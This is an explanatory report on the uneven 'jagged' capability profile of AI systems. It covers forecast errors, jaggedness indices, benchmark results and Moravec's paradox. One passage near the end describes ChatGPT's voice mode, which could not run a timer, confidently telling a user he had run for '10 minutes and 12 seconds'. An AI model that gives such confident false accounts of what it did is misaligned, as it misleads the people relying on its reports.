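# The jagged capability frontier and why AI surprises run in both directions

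## What counts as a surprise, and what a jagged frontier is

The jagged capability frontier is the irregular boundary between the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do well and the tasks they do badly. Researchers call it jagged because it doesn't follow the order in which people would rank the same tasks by difficulty. A system may solve problems that most adults can't and then fail at something a child would get right. If systems exceed expectations in some kinds of work and fall short in others, the old question of whether people have overestimated or underestimated AI may have no single answer, and it may be better to answer it separately for each kind of work.

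In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best pre-university mathematicians. Contestants face six problems, and only about 8% win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025). A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. The Indian Express reported that they recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

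Someone who followed only the olympiad would conclude from a real result that people had underestimated AI, and someone who followed only the repair shop would conclude from another that they had overestimated it.

However, these two episodes don't show a single system excelling at one task and failing at another, because Google's olympiad entrant was a custom research model and Weeraman was using ordinary chatbots. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives a clearer example in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She describes a group of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, that scored around 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions whose answers are hard to find by searching the web. The same models struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture cross once or twice. Those models are old now, but the contrast is within single systems, which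 is what the word "jagged" is meant to describe.

### Surprises and forecast errors

A capability surprise, as used here, is a gap between a stated forecast of what AI would be able to do by a certain date and what it could actually do by then. The surprise is upward if AI did more than forecast or did it sooner, and downward if it did less or did it later. The definition excludes how many firms adopt AI and how much money it earns, because either can lag behind capability or run ahead of it by years.

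The definition requires a forecast written down beforehand, and only the olympiad gold clearly meets that requirement. Forecasters had published odds on it, which are scored in a later section. Nobody seems to have published odds on the repair-shop question. That failure startled people because they had taken success for granted, but nobody can check an expectation that wasn't recorded. The failure is therefore better treated as an illustration of a downward surprise than as a measured one.

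Where a forecast exists, the size of the surprise is the forecast error: the outcome minus the forecast for one task, with the sign arranged so that a positive number always means an upward surprise. Suppose that a forecaster writes in January that by December the best system will solve 40% of the problems on some mathematics test and correctly answer 90% of a set of questions about everyday errands. December comes, and the scores are 70% and 75%. The forecast error is +30 points for mathematics and −15 points for errands. (For a forecast of a date the subtraction has to run the other way. If a forecaster expects some ability in 2030 and it arrives in 2026, the error is +4 years, since the ability came early.)

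In this example, the system is better at errands than at mathematics, but errands are where the forecaster overestimated it. A surprise depends on the expectation as much as on the score. If everyone expects robots to be hopeless at folding shirts, and they are, the forecast error is zero and there is no surprise.

The outcome in the subtraction also needs to be defined carefully. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a version of Weeraman's question about a car wash 50 metres away spread across social media in February 2026. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) then put the question to 53 models through a commercial gateway. On a single try, 11 models chose driving, the correct answer. Over ten tries each, five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. OpenAI's GPT-5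 chose driving on the single try and then in seven of the ten. If a forecaster had said GPT-5 would "get this right", the sign of the forecast error would depend on whether "right" meant once, usually or always.

A model can give a run of correct answers without noticing the hidden condition. Li and colleagues point out that it might answer "drive" because driving is the cautious reply to questions of this kind, whether or not the car needs to be there. To test for this, they built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden condition and changes the answer that human raters prefer. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. All ten models tested sometimes picked the cautious option when nothing called for it, in 12% to 39% of trials depending on the model. Human raters did so about 10% of the time.

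Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the outcome can depend on the test. The model chose driving in all ten of Wunderlich's trials. It also never missed a hidden condition in Li and colleagues' scenarios, though it applied one that wasn't there in 18% of trials. Yet on the 1,145 trap questions in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), it avoided the trap only 44.5% of the time, and the best of the 12 models tested managed 54.8%. Wu and colleagues chose to keep questions that had already tripped a model, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in daily use. They also found that models could often supply the missing common sense once the researchers removed the distracting task around it. A forecast about "common sense" leaves open whether that counts as something the models can do, a problem that forecasting a score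 on a named test under stated conditions mostly avoids.

### Where the jagged frontier comes from

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe an experiment with management consultants. It came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. The results are now historical, and they concern GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time of the experiment.

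The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. Roughly half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be inside GPT-4's frontier. The tasks were parts of a realistic assignment about inventing and launching a new shoe, and they called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The working paper reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality.

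The remaining consultants got a business case that the researchers had picked because it lay outside the frontier. They had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands to back. Without the notes, the spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand. The consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

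Both assignments were ordinary consulting work. The researchers call the frontier jagged because some tasks fall within AI's reach while others, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level", fall outside it. A consultant had no obvious way to tell from the look of a task whether AI could do it.

The experiment has limits as evidence about AI itself. It measured people working with GPT-4, so the drop on the brand case reflects both the model's weakness and the consultants' willingness to go along with it. The researchers chose the brand case because it was outside the frontier, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed in 2023 but not how common they were. It also didn't compare GPT-4 with any earlier forecast of its abilities, so it shows only that those abilities were uneven, which is one part of the argument about surprises.

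On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had also run Tesla's self-driving work, used a companion phrase, "Jagged Intelligence", as the heading of a social media post. He used it to describe the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but still fail at very simple ones. In one of his examples, a model had just failed to say correctly whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, replied by pointing to the 2023 paper. ADS-L's *Phrase*, an entry on a mailing list about word origins, concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy.

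A jagged *frontier* is a pattern across tasks that anyone with a list of tasks and scores can check for, whereas jagged *intelligence* suggests something about what kind of thing a model is. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of general reasoning, told The Indian Express that AI lacks general intelligence and has instead "a lot of different skills". The argument about surprises depends only on the pattern across tasks, so it can begin without settling whether he is right.

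### Jagged by whose measure

People tend to drop a qualification in Karpathy's post when they repeat the phrase. He wrote that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, in both cases "by human standards". Toner makes the same point with a diagram of the frontier adapted from one of Mollick's. A dashed line runs through tasks that seem about equally hard to people. The AI frontier weaves back and forth across it, so some of these tasks are easy for the models, some are borderline and some are out of reach. The human line looks regular because the diagram measures difficulty by how hard tasks are for people.

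Whether a system looks jagged depends on how tasks are ranked. If they are ranked by how hard they are for a pocket calculator, people look erratic. They struggle to multiply two eight-digit numbers, which is trivial for a calculator, but can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd, which a calculator can't do at all. A system whose strengths and weaknesses matched ours would look smooth even if it were worse than us at everything, so a smoother system isn't necessarily more capable. Jaggedness is a mismatch between two capability profiles, meaning lists of scores on separate tasks, without any averaging.

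Karpathy contrasted the models with human brains, in which knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in a person but not in AI. That is probably too strong, since models that do well on one test often do well on others, and the strength of that tendency will matter later in this report. But the contrast explains why the repair-shop answer was so jarring to people who judge AI by human abilities, since they would expect anyone who could win an olympiad medal to know to bring the car.

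How easy people find a task also needs to be measured, not guessed. Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer the car-wash question with the same two options as the 53 models, and 71.5% of the people chose driving, far fewer than he had expected. Some presumably clicked without much thought, so the figure probably understates what people can do when they pay attention. Still, GPT-5 chose driving seven times out of ten, which is about the human average, so it is a poor example of a machine failing where every human succeeds, and the 33 models that never chose driving are much better ones.

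### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the argument that the overall question has no single answer goes like this:

1. AI systems have uneven capability profiles, measured against what people find hard.
2. So forecasts about AI come out with errors of mixed sign: too low for some tasks and too high for others.
3. So anyone who says that AI as a whole was overestimated, or underestimated, has to decide how much each task counts, and nobody has stated these weights.

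The claim that capability profiles are uneven is empirical, and tests of current systems can support or undermine it. The claim that forecast errors have mixed signs is also empirical, and it doesn't follow from unevenness alone. A forecaster who predicted the jagged profile exactly, including the olympiad gold and the car-wash blunders, would have no errors. One who underestimated the systems on every task would have only positive errors, however uneven the systems turned out to be. Mixed signs appear only if forecasters misjudged the *shape* of the profile, for example by expecting it to follow what humans find difficult, and didn't misjudge the general level so badly that all their errors had the same sign. Only a record of scored forecasts can show whether that happened.

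The need for weights follows from arithmetic alone. The forecaster described earlier had an error of +30 points on mathematics and −15 points on errands. If the two tasks count equally, the average error is +7.5 points, so the forecaster underestimated AI. If errands count three times as much as mathematics, perhaps because people run errands every day and rarely prove theorems, the average is −3.75 points, so the forecaster overestimated AI. Whenever at least one error is positive and at least one is negative, the average can be made positive or negative by changing the weights.

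The argument fails if every error has the same sign, because the same arithmetic then gives the same verdict for every set of weights, and the overall question can be answered without defending a choice of weights. The claim that nobody has stated the weights is easier to refute than the rest, because it describes how people have argued so far. A single forecaster could refute it by publishing a list of tasks, a weight for each and her reasons for each weight, though other people could still reject her weights.

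## How uneven today's AI systems are, and how the unevenness is measured

The argument's first step is that AI systems have uneven capabilities, and two striking examples aren't enough to support it. A model may score 90% on one test and 60% on another only because the second test is harder. To measure how uneven a system is, researchers have to put scores from different tests on a common scale.

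### The jaggedness index

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes such a scale. For each task, all of which people have also attempted, the researchers subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score. A model with a z-score of +1 is one standard deviation above the average person, ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve.

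Some z-scores come out enormous, because computers can be thousands of times better than people at certain things, and one such task would swamp all the others. So the researchers clip every z-score at a limit, C, for which they suggest 3. A score of +12 becomes +3, and a score of −7 becomes −3. The jaggedness index, J, is then the standard deviation of the model's own clipped z-scores across the tasks:

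z = (x − μ) / σ, clipped to lie between −C and +C

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄)² ]

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of human scores on it, N is the number of tasks, and z̄ is the average of the clipped z-scores. The index runs from 0 to C. A model gets 0 if it has the same z-score on every task, even if it performs far below the human average.

Morris and colleagues examine how two of Google's models perform on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for school students who did well in an earlier round. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

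| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | +0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores average +0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from that average, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's two z-scores average +1.38, and each is 0.91 away, so its index is 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests, and its scores are more even because it improved much more on the puzzles, where the older model had been worse than most people.

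### What the index leaves out

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between two z-scores, and one more task could change it a lot. A third z-score of −3 would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's index from 1.50 to 2.05, while a third score of +0.49 would lower it to 1.23. Two tasks also can't show whether the model was weak at visual reasoning in general or only at this kind of puzzle. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the arithmetic. They say they don't endorse these two benchmarks in particular, and they leave measuring real models to later research.

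Even the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is less informative than it looks, because both tests have a maximum score. The maximum of 15 on AIME is a z-score of +2.50, while a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is only +1.57. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve in mathematics and plenty on the puzzles, so almost any better model would have appeared less uneven. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because people's scores on the two tests have different averages and spreads.

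Clipping is deliberate, but it causes a similar problem. Suppose a model has z-scores of +4 and 0, and its successor has +10 and +1. The gap between the best and worst task grows from 4 to 9. After clipping at 3, though, the first model's scores are +3 and 0 and the successor's are +3 and +1, so the index falls from 1.5 to 1.0. That fall would mislead anyone who cares about superhuman peaks, for instance because of what a model could do in a cyberattack. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, or using a method based on medians, which extreme scores affect less. They also keep the full list of z-scores, which they call a jaggedness profile, alongside the index.

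Clipping can also make troughs look shallower. When nearly everyone gets a task right, the human standard deviation is tiny. If people average 99% with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 95% is four standard deviations below the human average. The index records this as −3, the same value it would give a model that scored 0%.

The choice of comparison group matters at least as much as the choice of limit. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline is a group of strong contestants, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the baseline for the puzzles is the general public. If the mathematics baseline were also the general public, and ordinary adults averaged 1 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 1 (probably a reasonable guess), both models would reach the +3 limit in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise to about 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro's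 to about 1.3, although neither model's abilities would have changed.

Results also depend on how much time people get. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI agents scored roughly four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit, but at 32 hours the experts outscored the agents by two to one. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a z-score calculated at only one of those time limits would still have missed the result at the other.

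Researchers can also study unevenness without a human baseline. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of 19 language models on 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how one might detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept proposing ideas until it produced one that was incoherent or too close to an earlier idea, and its score was the number of ideas that passed. Models that did well on a similar test of general creativity tended to do well on this one (correlation 0.76), but the ranking changed. The stronger models were also more uneven across questions, producing many ideas on some and very few on others.

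That seems to contradict the Gemini example, in which the better model was smoother. The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. A test with a maximum score bunches strong models' scores near the top, whereas a count of ideas has a minimum of zero but no maximum, so a model with a higher average has more room to vary. The study's models, which include o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now. A claim that AI is getting more or less jagged therefore means little unless we know which tasks, people and scale it is based on.

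### The peaks in late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research in their own field, then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a computer can check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. It also reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

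The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven others, which left 43. The flawed problems can't account for the jump, because a model that failed all 19 of them could still have scored 62% on the original set.

OpenAI's connection to the test is a better reason for caution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. But Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 90.2% on the corrected set, so most of the rise doesn't depend on that access. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts tended to look for numerical shortcuts, whereas the successful solution was quite close to his own.

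In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham), Epoch introduced a harder set of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The z-score for this result is undefined because nobody had solved any of the problems, so the human average and standard deviation are both zero and the formula would divide by zero. Judging whether a task is a peak or a trough requires some idea of how people would do on it, as well as the AI's raw score.

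The other result is from ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar, abstract environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% for the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. But the 99.9% score relied on a special harness (a harness is the software that sits between the model and the test). With the neutral harness that the test's organisers provide, Astra scored 62.7%.

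Morris and colleagues distinguish the model alone from the whole system, with its tools and interface, and say that the two may have different profiles. On ARC-AGI-3 the difference is 37 points. The 99.9% score is more useful for judging what AI can do with the best available support, and the 62.7% score for comparing models on equal terms. The organisers note that these closed, predictable puzzles don't capture how open-ended the real world is.

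AI systems are uneven even within the fields where they do best. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks down Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Astra led overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable's 167. These scores compare the models with each other, not with human mathematicians or programmers.

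### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of 544 prompts that most people should find easy, described in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

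The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Models had no web search and couldn't run code.

The researchers report two measures for families. The lenient one, "Family pass@4", measures whether a model can solve a family at least once over repeated attempts. Under the strict one, "Family pass⁴", a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts (16 out of 16). The strict measure estimates the model's reliability floor, or how often it succeeds *every* time on repeated and slightly varied versions of an easy task.

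Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and scored 100% on the lenient measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Some of the drop from 97% to 85.8% is expected, because even occasional errors make a long run of correct answers less likely. But if a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The top five did far better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. They get most families right every time and make repeated mistakes on the rest.

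Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the main visual errors as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures appear in 316 of the exam's 544 prompts (58%), but these prompts still produced nearly twice as many wrong answers per prompt as text-only ones, and possibly more. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

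Whether these results are a trough depends on what they are compared with. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models. Since nobody can pass a family without getting its original question right, the average rater couldn't have scored above 90.8% on the strict measure either, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% would beat the average person under the exam's own rule. People often answer dull questions carelessly, and the raters may have done so. But if the figure is right, the best models did at least as well as the raters, though not perfectly and perhaps not as well as a careful person could. Any clear gap below human performance would have to be in particular kinds of question, most likely the visual ones, or in the weaker models.

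### Clocks, charts and household robots

The trade publication R&D World, citing the 2026 AI Index, reports that the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. The Index's examples come largely from 2025 and models have changed a good deal since, so 50.1% is better treated as a score from the start of 2026 than as a measure of what the newest models can do.

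AI can still do well on some visual tasks. According to the same account of the Index, top models came within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts on MMMU, a test built around diagrams, charts, tables and equations. Performance on visual material was also uneven in November 2026, when a reporter gave several AI tools the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 found that the formulas in the file had turned into garbled text, converted the pages into images, and got all 74 questions right. The free version of another tool, Perplexity, got 71 right but left two blank because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph. This was one informal trial with different settings for each tool, so it can't rank them, but it suggests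 that a single entry for "vision" in a capability profile would average some very good results with some poor ones.

The troughs include difficult research work as well as tasks that a child can do. The Index also puts the best systems below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of research work, the best system scored 38.8%, while experts with PhDs scored 83.5%. These tasks are hard for people too, but trained people do them much better than AI systems.

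The lowest score is for physical tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite the Index's finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. They assume, rather than measure, a human score of 100%, on the grounds that people routinely do such tasks. Like the clock score, the 12% figure is probably out of date, and a few months can matter in this field.

The 12% for household tasks and the 97.6% for mathematics come from different systems, as do the olympiad gold and the repair-shop blunder. A robot may fail because its software misjudges a scene or because its gripper can't hold a wet plate. Together the two scores show how uneven AI is as a field, which is what matters when asking whether people overestimated AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores and the breakdown of Astra's maths and software scores are better evidence of unevenness within a single system, though the contrasts are much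 smaller.

These tests may miss some weaknesses. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one writer's impressions and other users' reactions. But the model's first place on Humanity's First Exam doesn't rule the problem out. The exam consists of single questions with definite answers, so a model could score perfectly on it and still misread vague instructions over a long piece of work.

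### How people choose the failures

Collections of easy questions that AI gets wrong are biased because people choose the questions for those failures, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. They began with failures that had spread on X and Reddit, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. An original question could enter the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, in tests during May and June 2026. It also needed what they call "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd next to the model's other abilities.

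As a result, the exam can't show how common such failures are, and neither can Wu and colleagues' trap questions. If the models reliably answered 9,900 of 10,000 everyday questions, researchers could build an exam from the other 100. They could build a very similar one if the models failed on 5,000. The Shock Value rule is a further problem for a tally of surprises, because it admits a question only if reviewers expect the models to answer it correctly. A list made that way will consist almost entirely of apparent overestimates, however capable the models are.

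The bias is weaker for the newest models, though. The five models in the selection tests included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or the others that lead the results. Nobody picked the questions because Astra got them wrong, so its remaining errors are fairer evidence of a weakness. But one of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and one wrong answer from it was enough to include a question. So the top scores of 96% to 98% can't show how much the best models have improved since the spring, because the best models at that time may already have answered most of these questions correctly.

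People also select peaks. Companies choose which results to put in a launch announcement, and thezvi remarks that OpenAI's graphs for GPT-6.2 are, as always, "somewhat selected" to make the models look good. Test designers add to the effect. Epoch wrote Tier 4 because models had begun to outgrow the first three tiers, so scores started near zero and were always likely either to rise dramatically or to stay embarrassingly flat. Putting the most impressive peaks next to the most ridiculous troughs exaggerates the unevenness of the tasks in between, which make up most work.

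AI systems also improve at tasks they used to do badly. Gemini's z-score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from −1.02 to +0.47 in one generation. Margondai and colleagues recount that in 2023, people scored 92% on GAIA, a set of questions that are conceptually simple for humans, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools scored 15%. AI agents' scores have risen substantially since. Some models now get the car-wash question right every time, but that alone proves little, because the question is famous and they may have seen it, with its answer, during training. This is a good reason for Humanity's First Exam to test variations on each question and keep 432 of its 544 prompts private.

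The remaining failures often reflect unreliability rather than inability. Across 12 representative models in the exam, scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% on the lenient measure and from 18.6% to 92.4% on the strict one. Even the weakest of these models could solve nearly every family at some point, but not every time. As with GPT-5 and the car wash, a forecast of success could be right or badly wrong depending on the measure. The lenient measure may be enough for someone who can check the answers and try again, but a company that wants software to act unsupervised a thousand times a day needs something like the strict one.

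In other cases the model lacks a tool. R&D World describes a video in which a man asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile, told it to stop a few seconds later, and got the answer "10 minutes and 12 seconds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the voice model couldn't start a timer, and guessed that a fix might take another year. The model failed at something any cheap phone can do because OpenAI hadn't connected it to a timer, so the failure reveals little about how well it reasons. The confident false answer is a separate failure that a timer wouldn't necessarily fix.

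## Why some hard tasks come early and some easy ones late

ChatGPT's voice mode couldn't time a run because nobody had connected it to a timer. Most gaps in what AI can do have less obvious causes, and the proposed explanations range from human evolution to the details of how companies train their models. A forecaster who had known the right explanation early enough would have been surprised less often.

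### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

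Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when research groups at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. Programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had built desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but the robots available to move the pieces were still unreliable.

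Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both very well. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it in absolute terms, though nobody noticed until there were machines to compare them with. On this view, a task feels easy because the brain does it well, and that feeling is a poor guide to how much work the task takes.

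Moravec tried to measure that work in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). He estimated that the retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or one billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion. (In *Mind Children* he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got ten trillion.) *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts that AI researchers' computers had stayed at about one million operations per second for decades. That was plenty for algebra but about a thousandth of what he estimated was needed to match the retina, which handles the first stage of sight.

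### Where the paradox held and where it failed

To predict surprises from Moravec's paradox, we also need to know what people expected. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the same tasks are hard for machines and for people. If Moravec is right, she will underestimate AI at abstract reasoning and overestimate it at perception and movement. But a forecaster who already accepts the paradox will be surprised only where it fails, for example if a perceptual skill turns out to be easier for machines than Moravec thought.

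Handling everyday objects fits the paradox well, since robots were still failing at most household tasks at the start of 2026. Moravec's main point was that such tasks are harder than they look, but he was still far too optimistic about them. In 1991 he expected the first "universal robots" between 2000 and 2010. They would be able to handle most objects, and some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He was at least 15 years too early, which is a large downward surprise.

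He also got the order wrong. In his schedule, robots would learn to handle objects, then to adapt, then to imagine their surroundings, and would acquire human-like reasoning only between 2030 and 2040. Language models reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics in 2025 without a body. This is only partly an upward surprise, because he was forecasting a machine with most human abilities and expected separate reasoning programs to keep improving in the meantime. Still, he thought general intelligence would come through robotics. In an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) hosts online, he called it a "giant mistake" to seek full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. Language models learn mostly from text, which is about as close to that surface as training data can get. But they also need the enormous computing power and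 stores of knowledge that he said intelligence would require.

Moravec's forecast of computing power held up better. He expected a $10,000 computer to perform ten trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations per second, similar to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. If computing power had been the main obstacle, robots with access to such chips should be much better at housework than they are.

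Speech and image recognition fitted the paradox for a long time and then stopped fitting it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) note in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI took close to 20 years to reach human level on the early speech and handwriting benchmarks, but only about two years on more recent benchmarks of language and reasoning. Some of that difference must be due to timing, since the recent benchmarks appeared when computing power was far more plentiful. Around 2012 and 2013, researchers trained deep neural networks on graphics chips, and object recognition improved sharply. Anyone who had used the paradox in 2011 to forecast slow progress would have had an upward surprise. Software learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs more than a decade before it won olympiad gold, the opposite of the order the paradox suggests.

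Part of the reason is probably that Moravec's contemporaries were mostly writing rules for computers to follow. A programmer can write down the rules of algebra, but nobody can write down how they recognise a friend's face. A neural network can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. The scientific ideas behind deep learning largely existed before *Mind Children* came out, but in 1991 Moravec listed neural nets among the fads of the 1980s that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

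### Is the paradox only about interesting tasks?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all possible tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead talk about the tasks that interest them, which are either easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both (noughts and crosses) or hard for both (predicting stock prices, deciphering lost scripts). He concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict what will be easy or hard for AI.

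A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. If 1,000 tasks are split evenly among the four groups, the correlation between human difficulty and machine difficulty is zero. If researchers forget the two boring groups, the correlation among the 500 tasks they remember is −1, a perfect inverse relationship. If they also remember a tenth of the boring tasks, it is still −0.82.

*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes a similar case. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The paper lists single-digit arithmetic and drawing simple shapes as easy for both people and computers, and geopolitical forecasting as hard for both. But it calls the paradox a useful observation that needs rephrasing, and objects mainly to the idea that human and machine difficulty are opposites.

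I think that is the right response to the strong version of the paradox, and it also applies to lists of AI surprises. Someone who predicts what machines will find hard from what people find hard gets the boring tasks right, so leaving those tasks out makes her look like a worse forecaster than she is.

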